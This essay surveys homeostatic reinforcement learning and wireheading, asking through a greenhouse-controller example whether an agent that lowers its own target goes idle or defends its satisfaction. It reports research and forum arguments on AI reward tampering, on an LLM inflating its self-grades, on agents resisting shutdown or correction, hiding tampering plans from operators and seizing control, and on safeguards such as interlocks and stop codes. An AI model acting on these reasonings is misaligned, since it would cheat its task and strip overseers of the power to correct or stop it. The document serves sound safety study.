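# Does an Agent That Lowers Its Own Target Stay Inert or Defend Its Satisfaction?

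## How can an agent satisfy itself by lowering its own target?

Homeostasis is the process by which a living body keeps its internal conditions, such as temperature or blood sugar, within a narrow range. A thermostat works in a similar way, comparing a room's temperature with a setting and switching the heating on when the room is too cold. The value toward which such a system steers a measured variable is usually called the set-point, or target.

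An agent can close the gap between its state and its target by raising the state or lowering the target. An ordinary thermostat cannot lower its own target, because a person sets it. A learning program that can change its own settings could lower its target, which would close the gap without improving anything in the world. What such a program does afterwards is disputed.

### Drive and reward

The formula that most later work starts from comes from two neuroscientists, Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*. They define the drive as the distance between the present state and the set-point. With h for the measured state and s for the set-point, the simplest version for a single variable is

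D(h) = |s − h|

The drive is zero at the set-point and grows equally in both directions, so being too hot counts as much as being too cold. The full version covers many variables, such as glucose, temperature and water balance, and has two exponents that can make the drive climb more steeply the further the state is from the set-point. That steepening lets the model reproduce the fact that food is worth more to a hungrier animal.

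The other half of the theory is reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent tries actions, receives a number called the reward after each one, and gradually comes to favour the actions that bring the most reward over time. Such agents usually multiply the value of a reward by a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, for each step of delay, so that the same reward is worth less the later it comes. In the standard set-up the reward comes from the agent's environment. Homeostatic reinforcement learning moves it indoors: as Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, explain, the agent computes the reward from information inside its own body. Keramati and Gutkin's rule is that the reward for a step equals the drive before the step minus the drive after it:

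r = D(h before) − D(h after)

Getting closer to the set-point earns a positive reward and drifting away earns a negative one. Staying put earns nothing, whether the agent stays put at the set-point or far from it. An agent already at the set-point can only lose by moving, a consequence that Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues (2023), in *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, spell out for salt appetite. (Other reward formulas exist, and the choice among them matters for the dispute.)

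### A greenhouse controller

Suppose a greenhouse's heating controller has a set-point of 20 °C and its thermometer reads 15 °C. If we count this 5 °C gap as one unit of drive, each degree is worth 0.2 units. The choice of unit doesn't affect the argument. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (Yoshida and Man, 2024) also puts an arbitrary scaling constant in front of the same formula.

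The controller can run the heater until the house reaches 20 °C, which brings the drive to |20 − 20| / 5 = 0. If it has write access to its own settings, it can instead change the set-point from 20 to 15, which brings the drive to |15 − 15| / 5 = 0 but leaves the tomatoes at 15 °C. Either way, the drive falls from 1 to 0 and the rewards, before discounting, add up to 1. Someone who saw only the drive could not tell which had happened.

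A controller that has taken the second route is a self-satisfied agent, meaning one that has brought its drive to zero by altering its target or its error signal rather than by meeting the original target. "Satisfied" means only that D = 0 and implies nothing about feelings.

Why would a learner take that route, if both pay 1? Because of the discount factor. Say the heater warms the house by one degree per step and the discount factor is 0.9. Heating then earns 0.2 on each of five steps, and the discounted total is

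0.2 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.656) ≈ 0.82

Rewriting the target takes one step and immediately gives the agent the full reward of 1. Without rewriting it, the agent gets 0.82, even before subtracting any penalty for fuel use.

This result sits awkwardly next to the main theorem of homeostatic reinforcement learning. Keramati and Gutkin prove that an agent which discounts the future and collects as much reward as possible also keeps its drive as low as possible over time. The proof is short. Call the drive at the start D₀, the drive after one step D₁, and so on, and write γ for the discount factor. The discounted rewards are

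(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

and collecting terms gives

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The starting drive D₀ is given, so the only way to raise the total is to shrink the second bracket, the discounted sum of all later drives. For an animal with a fixed set-point, as the theory assumes, this makes seeking reward equivalent to staying healthy. Its founders mention a set-point that adapts to experience only as a possible extension, which might help explain drug tolerance and obesity. The algebra still holds if the controller can move the set-point itself, but the controller can then make every later drive zero by rewriting the target. This gives it the best possible score, which no longer has anything to do with 20 °C.

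That calculation assumes that the controller measures the drive before the rewrite against the old target and the drive after it against the new one. If it measured both against the old target, the rewrite would earn 1 − 1 = 0. The two sides of the dispute make different assumptions about how an agent judges changes to itself.

### Wireheading

Lowering one's own target is a form of what AI researchers call wireheading, which means raising one's own reward signal by tampering with the process that produces it. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) traces the term to 1954 experiments in which James Olds and Peter Milner implanted electrodes in rats' brains. The rats could trigger the current themselves, and they did so compulsively instead of seeking natural rewards such as food.

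Africa and Ting also produced a small modern example, in which two modest-sized language models performed a task and then graded their own work. When the grade itself served as the reward, one of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, soon received about 0.95 out of 1 for its one-sentence news summaries, while their actual quality, measured against reference summaries, stayed near 0.05. Quality reached about 0.20 when that outside measure set the model's reward instead. Not all of the inflation was tampering, since the model's self-grades for summaries were about 0.55 too high even when they had no effect on the reward, compared with about 0.92 too high when they determined it.

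People use "wireheading" for several things that are worth keeping apart. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish tampering with the reward function, the rule that turns information about the world into a reward, from tampering with the information that goes into it. A short forum post, *Clarifying wireheading terminology*, adds a further case, in which the agent leaves both alone and directly overwrites the number that comes out, and reserves the word "wireheading" for that. The definition above is broader and takes in all of these. In the greenhouse they look like this:

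| What the controller does | House | Reading | Target | Drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 °C | 15 °C | 20 °C | 1 |
| Heats the house | 20 °C | 20 °C | 20 °C | 0 |
| Lowers the target | 15 °C | 15 °C | 15 °C | 0 |
| Puts a warm lamp beside the thermometer | 15 °C | 20 °C | 20 °C | 0 |
| Overwrites the stored drive with zero | 15 °C | 15 °C | 20 °C | 0 |

Lowering the target is a case of tampering with the reward function, because the target is one of the numbers inside the function. Like using the lamp or overwriting the drive, it leaves the house cold and the drive at zero. But the rest of the controller still works. Its thermometer reads correctly, and it still subtracts the reading from the target, so if the house cools to 13 °C, the drive rises to 0.4. A controller with a permanently overwritten drive would register zero at any temperature. The lamp is in between, since the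 drive stays at zero for as long as the lamp keeps the thermometer at 20 °C.

In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) gave simulated agents three needs that grow over time and a button that resets all of them to zero. Pressing the button changes the need levels that the reward function reads but not the function itself, so Metoyer rightly classes it as tampering with the input, although it resembles lowering a target. It is like changing the stored reading in the greenhouse from 15 to 20.

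### What could end the satisfaction

Fuel appears nowhere in the controller's drive formula, but the controller still has a reason to keep the tank full while it heats the house to 20 °C, because it cannot close the gap without fuel. This reason is instrumental, meaning that it exists only because a full tank serves another aim. According to Everitt and colleagues, an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases its reward. A controller that cannot influence fuel deliveries therefore has no instrumental goal concerning them, even if it needs the fuel. Rewriting the target meets both conditions, given write access and the reward rule above.

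The same test applies to anything that might undo the rewrite. Three kinds of event could do so.

A disturbance moves the measured variable away from the current set-point. If the target is 15 °C, a frost that cools the house from 15 to 13 °C is a disturbance, and so is a sunny afternoon that warms it to 20 °C. The grower wanted 20 °C all along, but with the lower target it produces a full unit of drive. How often disturbances happen depends on the agent's environment. Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, note that in the original theory the internal state changes only when the agent acts, so an agent could reach its set-point once and never act again. They consider this unrealistic, since a body uses up what it has eaten. In their version, the state drifts even when the agent does nothing, and chance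 events such as the weather or other agents' behaviour can also change it.

Retargeting happens when someone else restores or changes the agent's set-point. The grower notices the cold, opens the settings and puts the target back to 20 °C. The drive jumps from 0 to 1, although nothing in the house has changed. Everitt and colleagues describe a related hypothetical case, in which an agent is supposed to learn from its users whether to collect rocks or diamonds. The agent finds that it can get more reward by changing its own reward function and then avoiding correction.

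Unlike the other cases, shutdown does not raise the drive, because a controller without power cannot measure or compute a gap. The agent loses something by being shut down only if it would otherwise have kept collecting reward, which depends on the reward formula.

An agent can defend against disturbance, retargeting or shutdown in two ways. Reactive defence corrects a change after it has happened. If the greenhouse drops to 13 °C, for example, the controller turns on the heater until the reading is back at 15 °C. Rewriting the target again after the grower has restored it would also be reactive. Anticipatory defence acts in advance on whatever might cause one of these events. The controller could close the vents when frost is forecast or, much more drastically, lock the grower out of the settings. Only anticipatory defence is possible against shutdown, because a controller that is off cannot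 react.

Anticipation does not require anything very sophisticated. Keramati and Gutkin discuss an experiment in which Mansfield and Cunningham gave rats daily injections of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, each preceded by a distinctive cue. The rats' temperature fell markedly on the first day, but the fall gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the rats got the cue without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal because their bodies had learned to warm up in advance. In Keramati and Gutkin's simulation of the experiment, agents that learned only from the drive-reduction reward came to do the same, although they had no deviation to correct when the cue came. Both the rats and the simulated agents were defending a set-point they had not chosen, so the experiment shows that a system can act before its drive rises, but leaves open whether one would do so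 for a target it had lowered itself. The theory also predicts that animals can learn anticipatory actions that are not bodily reflexes, such as pressing a lever for warmth when a signal predicts cold, but the alcohol experiment did not test this.

The dispute is about whether an agent that has lowered its own target will become inert, defend its satisfaction, or do neither. The inertness claim is that the agent becomes idle, and therefore harmless, because its drive is zero and it has nothing left to do. The defence claim is that it has instrumental reasons to protect its new target and its present state, and that it may therefore resist people who would correct it or switch it off.

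## Why might a self-satisfied agent do nothing?

The argument for inertness is that an agent that acts only to reduce its drive has no motive to act once the drive is zero, so it stops. People who find this reassuring usually add that changing a target is easier than any task worth giving to a powerful machine, so a capable agent would change its target early, before it had done much to the world. Most of the reassurance comes from that addition, because otherwise an agent could do a great deal of damage before it stopped.

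Suppose the greenhouse controller has lowered its target to 15 °C, and only its own actions can change the temperature or the settings. One step of heating would then earn it −0.2, while doing nothing would earn 0, the best it can get.

If the controller also has a water valve that doesn't affect the temperature, opening it earns 0 too, so the formula gives the controller no reason to prefer either opening the valve or leaving it shut. Predicting that it will stay idle requires a further assumption, such as a penalty of 0.01 for every action, which would make opening the valve worth −0.01. The problem extends to more actions if the controller has overwritten its stored drive with a permanent zero. Even using the heater then earns 0, so without a penalty for acting, the formula gives the controller no reason to avoid overheating the tomatoes.

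### The Lebowski theorem

The best-known version of the argument is a joking tweet in which the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach wrote that no superintelligent AI would bother with anything harder than hacking its own reward function. He called this the Lebowski theorem, after the idle hero of the film *The Big Lebowski*. In the blog post *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence*, the tweet appears as an answer to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI that turns the Earth and then outer space into paperclip factories. Bach's AI would foresee how hard that is and change itself to stop caring about paperclips.

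The blogger also quotes an earlier version of this idea from Stanisław Lem's 1971 novel *The Futurological Congress*, in which a sufficiently bright machine compares doing its task with getting out of it and takes whichever is easier. Lem's "mimicretin" is a computer that plays stupid so that people will leave it alone. It is idle in much the way Bach had in mind, but it is already deceiving its owners to stay idle.

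Bach offered no proof. *The Lebowski Theorem*, a forum post, gives a fuller case, intended as a charitable statement of the argument rather than an endorsement. In its example, an AI earns reward for the smiles its cameras count. The AI could fill the solar system with molecule-sized smiley faces, but it would be faster and less risky to feed the cameras fake pictures, raise the counter directly, or edit the source code so that the reward is always at its maximum.

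Discounting can make an early reward worth far more than the same reward later. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward of 1 that arrives after a thousand steps is worth 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, at the start. The same reward after ten steps of editing code is worth about 0.90.

An agent may not know whether the shortcut exists, however. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, worked out how sure it would have to be. They imagined a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite its own inputs, including its reward, before they reach it. Let P be the probability that the box exists and r the average reward, between 0 and 1, that the agent would get without using it. Using the box is worth at least P × 1. Ignoring it is worth at most

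P × r + (1 − P) × 1

where the last term generously assumes that in a world without the box the agent would earn the maximum anyway. The box is the better bet once P exceeds 1 / (2 − r). An agent that averages 0.5 at its ordinary work will therefore use the box by the time it is two-thirds sure of it, and one that averages 0.9 by the time it is about 91% sure. This holds for agents that maximise a reward signal. Ring and Orseau expect an agent built to gain knowledge to avoid constant use of the box, since inputs it has written itself teach it nothing about the world outside.

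Many AI safety researchers doubt that a capable agent would take the shortcut at all. As the author of *The Lebowski Theorem* reports the objection, a chess-playing machine would understand what winning a game really is, and so would see that editing its tally of wins doesn't count. The author gives two replies on Bach's behalf. If the designers reward the machine for the tally, why should it care what winning really is? And if it does understand and respect what people meant by "winning", it should also understand and respect an instruction not to endanger anyone, which would make safe AI much easier to build than the objectors believe. The objectors can answer that designers have to get such instructions right every time, and that one failure may be enough. Yampolskiy, who surveyed the question in 2013, concluded that wireheading in sufficiently capable self-improving machines was still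 an unsolved problem, although many people thought such machines would choose not to do it. (Much depends on whether the agent judges a change by its old standard or its new one.)

Unlike Bach, Tomasik (2014) expects more intelligent agents to be less likely to wirehead. His example of a satisfied machine is a light-seeking robot that ends up pressed against a lightbulb forever. The bulb acts like a drug, and the robot gets stuck and accomplishes little. He argues that more sophisticated agents would generally either not know how to wirehead or see that it would defeat their present goals, though he says he isn't sure of this. If he is right, the robot example offers little reassurance about more intelligent machines. The robot is harmless mainly because it is too simple to do much, and a machine intelligent enough to be dangerous would be less likely to get stuck the same way.

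### Using wireheading for safety

In 2019 the researcher David Manheim built on Bach's joke to argue that once an AI is smart enough to spend its time hacking its reward, it has no need to become smarter. Easily hacked rewards would therefore be a mild safeguard, because AI systems would stop improving before they became dangerously intelligent. He was fairly confident that an unsafe AI would sooner tamper with its reward than look for less direct ways to change the world to suit its objective.

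He was much less confident about what this implied for safety research, some of which aims to make AI systems unable to tamper with their rewards, or uninterested in doing so. If that research half succeeds, it stops AI systems from satisfying themselves and doing nothing, but doesn't make them safe, so moderate progress in safety could be far more dangerous than very little. He later suggested, again with low confidence, that work on safer self-driving cars or on limiting side effects might do net harm if people did it badly.

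One critic compared relying on the valve to aiming a rocket at Mars and accidentally hitting the Moon. The critic allowed that the risk of doom might be 90% rather than 99.9% for some kind of AI, but said nobody should plan around that possibility.

Alexey Turchin, who writes about existential risk, proposed using wireheading deliberately to stop an AI. In his "wireheading bomb", the designers leave the reward function in plain view in the AI's source code. If the AI gains access to that code in order to improve itself, it finds the reward function, sets it to the maximum and stops. He also described the reverse arrangement, in which the designers lock the reward function in a cryptographically protected box so that the AI can't wirehead by accident. They keep a secret string of numbers that the box scores as the maximum possible reward, and they give the AI this string when they want to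 stop it. Turchin hoped that an AI that knew about the stop code would cooperate with being stopped, because stopping would come with the largest reward it could get.

A reader replied that if every action has the same expected value after the hack, a program that chooses the best action could output any of them, not just "no action". The reader added that an AI that guessed the stop code existed might care only about getting it, and might behave badly enough to force people to use it. Turchin agreed that the device could turn a safe AI into a dangerous "addict". He intended it only as a last resort, after other controls had failed.

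In March 2026 another forum author proposed wireheading as a way to contain an AI. According to the proposal, any sufficiently capable agent that can reflect on itself will discover that an internal simulation delivers reward faster and more reliably than the outside world. The agent would then enter the simulation through its own reasoning, so designers wouldn't have to set a trap that it might recognise and avoid.

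The author saw that this alone would not make the agent idle, and added a condition called temporal decoupling, in which the agent loses any representation of a next moment. Without one, it can't make plans or protect a future self. Nobody knows how to build such an agent. The author considers corrupting the computer's clock, but that crashes the machine. Reducing the weight on future rewards leaves a machine that still works through one step after another. A loop of very high reward would produce the right outward behaviour, but the author concedes that an agent in such a loop still has every reason to preserve itself, because it now has something extremely valuable to lose. Stretching the agent's sense of time makes the problem worse, since each tick of the clock is then worth more.

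It might still be possible to test the agent by sending it inputs in sequence and seeing whether it responds. The argument is that an agent can't fake temporal decoupling while remaining dangerous, because faking requires the step-by-step processing that decoupling removes. But the tester sees only silence, and an agent that works normally, such as Lem's mimicretin, could pass by staying silent too.

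### Losing the power to act

All these proposals rely on an agent that could still act but has no reason to. *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011) introduced a thought experiment, the simpleton gambit, in which the agent would also give up the ability to act. LessWrong Wiki's *Simpleton Gambit* defines it as an offer of more reward than the agent could get in any other way, on condition that it modifies itself so that it can only ever take some default action. An agent that maximises its expected reward accepts the offer.

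Suppose an agent's ordinary work earns 0.5 per step and its discount factor is 0.9. Its future rewards are then worth 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5. An offer of 1 per step forever is worth 10, so the agent accepts. If it suspects a trick that would leave it with nothing, it should accept only if the offer is more than 50% likely to be genuine. An agent that accepts by mistake has given up the means to correct the error.

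Unlike the gambit, lowering a target does not guarantee the reward. In a greenhouse where nothing ever changes, the controller with the lowered target could give up the power to act without losing any reward, since its future rewards are zero either way. But in a greenhouse with frosts, it would be giving up the heater it needs to get back to 15 °C. An agent also doesn't generally become a simpleton by satisfying itself. Ring and Orseau compare the reward-maximising agent in their delusion box to a human drug user, except that the agent can still reason and receive information about the world.

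A designer can also make an agent stop regardless of whether it is satisfied. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes an agent with three safety interlocks, which stop it if someone presses a button, if it has run for longer than a fixed time, or if the total reward it expects from its best plan exceeds a limit set by the designer. Once stopped, it performs only a null action. Holtman meant the reward limit to protect against a sudden jump in the agent's power, since an agent that expects to achieve far more than anyone anticipated has probably become far more capable.

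The agent plans using a model of the world that leaves out the interlocks, so it has no direct incentive to disable them, though Holtman warns of indirect ones. For example, an agent might plan to threaten people into helping it, and block the stop button first so that the threats work. The interlock halts the agent before it takes a step only if the agent expects the plan to go well enough to push its projected reward past the limit.

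The reward limit would do poorly against a controller that lowers its target, because the reward for doing so isn't especially high. A limit of 0.9 would separate rewriting the target, which earned 1, from heating the house from 15 °C, which earned about 0.82. But on a morning when the house is at 10 °C, honest heating over ten steps is worth

0.2 × (1 + 0.9 + … + 0.9⁹) ≈ 1.30

and the same limit would shut down a controller that couldn't rewrite anything. When the house is at 19 °C, heating it and rewriting the target both earn 0.2 in a single step, and no limit can tell them apart.

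### Idle but not harmless

Suppose that the agent does stop. The inertness claim then takes one more step, from idle to harmless, and this step doesn't follow.

The most obvious problem is that the agent leaves its job undone, so the tomatoes are still at 15 °C. Ring and Orseau make the same point about agents that reprogram the hardware that delivers their reward. Such an agent is just doing its job from its own perspective, but it probably fails at the task people built it for. In a greenhouse this ruins a crop, and in a hospital's ventilation system it could kill people. Defenders of the safety valve can accept this because they are comparing a useless machine with one that kills everybody. By "harmless" they mean only that the agent doesn't actively do damage on a large scale.

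The agent might still do damage before it is satisfied. Holtman gives an example with a different agent, whose reward function people can update through an input terminal. The agent can make paperclips, which earns 10 per step, or use the terminal to enter a new reward function, which earns nothing now but 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ on the next step. Suppose people try to stop it and it gives itself a 1% chance of winning a fight with them. The fight is still worth about 10⁹⁹⁹⁸ before discounting, so Holtman concludes that the agent would start it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) contains a similar argument about agents that can't yet tamper with their reward but might be able to later. That possibility gives them reasons to preserve themselves and deceive people until they have enough power to tamper safely.

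In these examples, how much an agent would give up to change its settings depends heavily on how much it would gain. The greenhouse controller gains only 0.18 by rewriting its target instead of heating the house, so it wouldn't give up more than that to get into the settings. An agent that can set its own reward to an extremely large number has no such limit.

Responding to critics who described what a superintelligent wireheader might do, Manheim agreed that a superintelligent AI would do bad things unless its designers had robustly aligned it with human aims. But he argued that an AI becomes superintelligent through training, and can get there only if it doesn't wirehead at some earlier stage. On his account, an agent would wirehead while it was still too weak to hurt anyone. That is plausible if the reward is easy to reach, as it is for a controller with write access to its own target.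 If the reward is hard to reach, an agent may need considerable skill to get at it, and the same skill could make it dangerous.

The agent may also leave helper programs behind. One of Turchin's critics observed that an AI that had reached all its goals would have no incentive to turn off subprograms that were still running. Turchin conceded this could be a problem and suggested giving the AI its final reward before it created many subprograms.

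A commenter on Manheim's argument imagined a worse case, in which an AI wants to maximise the electric current in one of its own wires. Before modifying itself, it writes a second AI that cares about the current in that wire. Then it burns itself out. The second AI retrieves the fried circuit boards from the bin and devotes the resources of the universe to protecting and powering them. A reader of *The Lebowski Theorem* suggested that an AI that simply hacked its reward would be turned off within days, but that if it first built another AI to look after that reward, it could enjoy the maximum until the sun burned out. In both stories the original agent becomes inert, as Bach would expect, but the second AI protects the source of its satisfaction. Both require an agent that plans well ahead, and the first commenter allowed that a short-sighted one might just run the current through itself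 and stop there.

Even if an idle agent leaves nothing behind, a company whose AI has stopped responding will probably change the design, because it has an expensive product that doesn't work. The forum post *Artificial intelligence wireheading*, written by a self-described newcomer to the subject, describes a hypothetical cycle in which an AI "bricks" itself, or becomes useless, and its builders respond by making its reward function harder to reach. A more intelligent version then gets past the new safeguards and bricks itself too.

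Manheim's critics expected that repeated attempts would eventually produce a system that wasn't inert, whereas the newcomer expects every attempt to produce an inert one. One critic predicted that within weeks of the first failure, people who now had all the pieces for a superintelligence and no sense of safety would try again. Another told Manheim that holding back safety research would hardly help, because people want AI systems that do something besides hack their rewards, and the engineers who build them will secure whatever the systems are hacking. Manheim didn't dispute this. He replied that he had mostly wanted to note a consideration he hadn't seen anyone mention, which was relevant to deciding which kinds of safety work to prioritize.

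His safety valve therefore depends on builders failing to fix an obvious fault that they have strong commercial reasons to fix. Each repair also changes which agents people use, because builders replace the ones that satisfy themselves easily. An agent that could foresee its replacement might have a reason to protect its hacked reward from the people about to switch it off.

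## Why might it defend its satisfaction?

An agent might defend its satisfaction if it values reward, or a low drive, over many steps. It then has a lot of future satisfaction to lose, and people can take that away by restoring the old target or cutting the power. If the agent can foresee this, preventing it has value by the agent's own measure, even though its drive is zero now.

How much it is worth depends on the risk. Suppose an agent has fixed its reward at the maximum of 1 per step and has a discount factor of 0.9. If nobody ever interferes, its future rewards are worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. Now suppose that after each step there is a 10% chance that someone discovers the tampering and ends it, and that the agent gets nothing from then on. Each step then counts for only 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of the one before, and the total is

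1 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26

Removing the risk would be worth 4.74 to the agent. If it can protect itself by giving up less than that, doing nothing is no longer its best option.

### Wei Dai's objection to the safety valve

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI safety, argued in 2019 that a superintelligent AI that had hacked its reward function would probably want to protect itself and the hacked reward, including from operators trying to shut it down. The only way to be sure of that protection, he wrote, seemed to be for the AI to take over the universe and leave no agents in it except those aligned with itself. If the AI had no such motive, its builder would probably shut it down and try another design, which would probably be unsafe too. Dai was replying to David Manheim's suggestion that easily hacked rewards are a mild safeguard, and he concluded that they weren't much of one in either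 case.

Another commenter asked why an AI that was going to wirehead would alter only its reward and not also its "expectation operator", the part that predicts future rewards. Making that part predict certain survival would be much easier than taking over the universe. Dai answered that it is very easy to build an AI that wouldn't do this, because the AI would judge the change using its current predictions. For example, a greenhouse controller deciding whether to forge its own weather forecast would have to rely on the real forecast, which predicts frost either way. The same check doesn't stop a reward maximiser from hacking its reward, since it correctly predicts that the hack will bring it more reward.

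Dai's objection concerns an AI that is already superintelligent. When Manheim replied that an AI would probably get stuck on its reward before it became that capable, Dai agreed that this made more sense than Bach's original claim.

### Ring and Orseau's survival agents

Ring and Orseau had given a more formal version of the defence argument in 2011. At each step, their agent sends out an action for the world and a program that tells the delusion box how to change whatever comes back. They considered what four idealised agents would do with the box:

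- A reinforcement-learning agent adds up the rewards it expects over a fixed number of coming steps.
- A goal-seeking agent gets 1 when its observations show that it has reached its goal. This can happen only once, and each step of delay halves the value.
- A prediction-seeking agent gets 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next input.
- A knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many possible explanations of its environment as it can by some future date.

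All the agents except the knowledge-seeking one use the box to satisfy themselves. The goal-seeking agent feeds itself observations that satisfy the goal, and the prediction-seeking agent replaces the world with a sequence that is easy to predict.

So far the agents are immortal, so they have nothing to lose by using the box. Ring and Orseau then place each agent's program inside the environment, which can read and rewrite it. They compare these agents with a survival agent, which gets 1 on every step when its program is still the original and 0 otherwise. Their main result is that the reinforcement-learning agent "under reasonable circumstances" behaves exactly like the survival agent.

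They argue for this in a special case. The only things the environment can do to the agent's program are leave it alone or replace it with a "simpleton", which always takes the same action and makes the box deliver a reward of zero. The agent can change its reward and still see everything else, including what its true reward would have been. It also knows exactly how the environment works, so it has nothing to learn.

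Under these conditions, the agent sets the box to 1 and receives a reward of 1 as long as its program is intact, and the reward is 0 once the simpleton has replaced it. The survival agent scores itself the same way and looks the same number of steps ahead. Both agents therefore value an action only by the number of those steps for which it keeps the program intact. If one action would keep it intact for eight of the next ten steps and another for only three, the actions are worth 8 and 3 to both agents.

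Ring and Orseau describe their results as statements and arguments rather than theorems and proofs. They think it reasonable to assume that an agent that has to learn about its environment will end up behaving the same way, but they don't show it. The result also depends heavily on the simpleton's reward of zero. If the replacement program left the box set to 1, the original agent would lose nothing by the change and would have no reason to resist it. (This is why an agent might accept the simpleton gambit.)

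An agent that cares only about survival isn't necessarily aggressive, either. Ring and Orseau describe an environment that deletes the survival agent's program for one step, then restores it, whenever the agent tries a particular action. Once the agent is confident enough that it is in such an environment, it never tries the action again, even if the action has since become harmless. Such a cautious agent could look inert from outside.

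The goal-seeking agent has a harder choice than the reinforcement-learning agent, because its fake observations replace the real ones and it can no longer see threats coming. It might first find a safe state, by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and then use the box for long enough to meet its goal. Or it might pursue the goal in the real world instead. It can reach the goal only once, so any later change to its program makes it no worse off. It therefore has a reason to defend itself only until it succeeds.

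The prediction-seeking agent could collect reward from the box indefinitely, so it has something to protect. Its simpleton replacement would pass on the world's real, complicated inputs, which the agent would often predict wrongly. However, using the box blinds the agent, and it can't watch for danger without accepting prediction errors. Ring and Orseau call this a "cruel dilemma" and suspect that the agent would find the box quite appealing anyway.

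Even the knowledge-seeking agent, which doesn't deceive itself, tries to stop the environment from altering it, because it has to stay intelligent to keep learning. So the motive to survive doesn't come from self-satisfaction. But the knowledge-seeking agent also has to investigate the world, while the reinforcement-learning agent already has its maximum reward and only has to work on surviving.

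### Planning to tamper later

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors apply this reasoning to an agent that has not yet tampered with anything. They compare the agent to a grizzly cub that learns to do tricks for fish. Once the bear is full-grown, it can take the fish from the trainer's hands and no longer has any reason to do the tricks.

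The AI's reward is a number in a computer's memory. People train the AI by rewarding it for carrying out requests, and a simple agent may just associate reward with doing what people ask. An agent that understands its own hardware may notice that every past success also put a high value in a particular memory location. If it could write to that location itself, it could get the maximum reward at every step, even when nobody had asked it for anything. But its operators might notice and switch it off. To prevent this, and to secure electricity and spare parts, it might want control over much of the economy. Until it had a workable plan for that, it would do better to hide its intentions and behave well.

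Suppose that such an agent earns 0.5 per step for ordinary work, has a discount factor of 0.99, and expects to be able to tamper safely in ten steps' time, after which it will get 1 per step. Working until then and tampering afterwards is worth

0.5 × (1 + 0.99 + … + 0.99⁹) + 0.99¹⁰ × 100 ≈ 4.8 + 90.4 = 95.2

The prospect of tampering nearly doubles what the agent would lose if someone switched it off today, because its future would otherwise be worth 50. If it tampered now, it would expect only 50, because there is a 50% chance that its operators would catch it at once and leave it with nothing. It therefore does better to wait and hide its plan to tamper. With a discount factor of 0.5, the prospect of tampering in ten steps would add only about 0.001 to the value of its future.

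Bengio and his co-authors, relying on a 2022 result by Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, think the only correct conclusion an agent can draw from its training is that it should tamper with its reward. A participant in the forum thread *AGI and Wireheading* disputes that the agent would draw this conclusion. If an AI gets reward for earning money, then "I am rewarded for earning money" and "I am rewarded when this memory location holds a high number" fit its experience equally well. An AI that resembles a brain will probably have learned to want money long before it understands its own memory. Because its predictions about reward keep coming true, nothing pushes it to change what it wants. It would start to want the high number only after it had tampered and seen that the number brings reward even without the money, and an AI that wants money has a reason not to try. If this is right, the prospect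 of tampering motivates only agents that already care about the reward itself.

Some designs would produce an agent that defends its satisfaction. The forum post *Reward button alignment* considers an AI that is rewarded when people press a physical button, and that sees each press before the reward arrives. The author expects the AI to become addicted to the button. While it couldn't get hold of the button, it would work hard for presses, perhaps even earning its owners a billion dollars. Once it could, it would seize the button and probably try to kill most or all of the people who might interfere.

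### Defending a modest target

These agents all protect the highest reward they can get. The greenhouse controller is protecting a setting of 15 °C.

Suppose the grower puts the target back to 20 °C. Under the drive-reduction rule the controller loses 1 at once. If it can lower the target again on the next step, it gets the 1 back at a discount, and the whole episode costs it 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. If the grower has also taken away its write access, it has to heat the house instead, which earns 0.2 on each of the next five steps:

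−1 + 0.2 × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.656 + 0.590) ≈ −0.26

The controller would give up at most about 0.26 to keep the grower out of the settings, compared with 4.74 for the agent with the maximum reward. It would lose even less, about 0.06, from a frost that cools the house to 13 °C, because it soon recovers most of the loss by heating. A two-degree drop from the original target of 20 °C would have caused the same loss. Lowering the target hasn't made the controller less sensitive to disturbances, although 15 °C may be easier to maintain in winter.

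A motive this small can still matter if defence requires little effort. If each action carries a penalty of 0.01 and the controller can lock the settings with a single command, locking them is worthwhile. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, argues that people's power to override an agent lowers how much of its goal it can expect to achieve, for almost any goal. This gives the agent an incentive to weaken that power if it can do so at a net gain. If it has no such option, the override still lowers what it can expect to achieve but gives it no reason to act. Clark accepts that the argument gives the direction of the incentive but not its size, and so can't predict what an agent will do.

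Modest wants can also give an agent less reason to defend its satisfaction, because people can easily meet them. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences*, a forum post, proposes that developers give an AI whatever it wants that takes few resources to provide, unless they catch it undermining their control. In the post's example, an AI wouldn't trade a guaranteed reward of 1 for anything with more than a 1% chance of ending in 0. If it is 97% confident that its developers will keep their promise, it has no reason to try to seize control unless its chance of success is higher than about 97%. The author doesn't expect this to restrain AIs vastly more powerful than people, and warns that an AI might overestimate its chances or not believe the promise.

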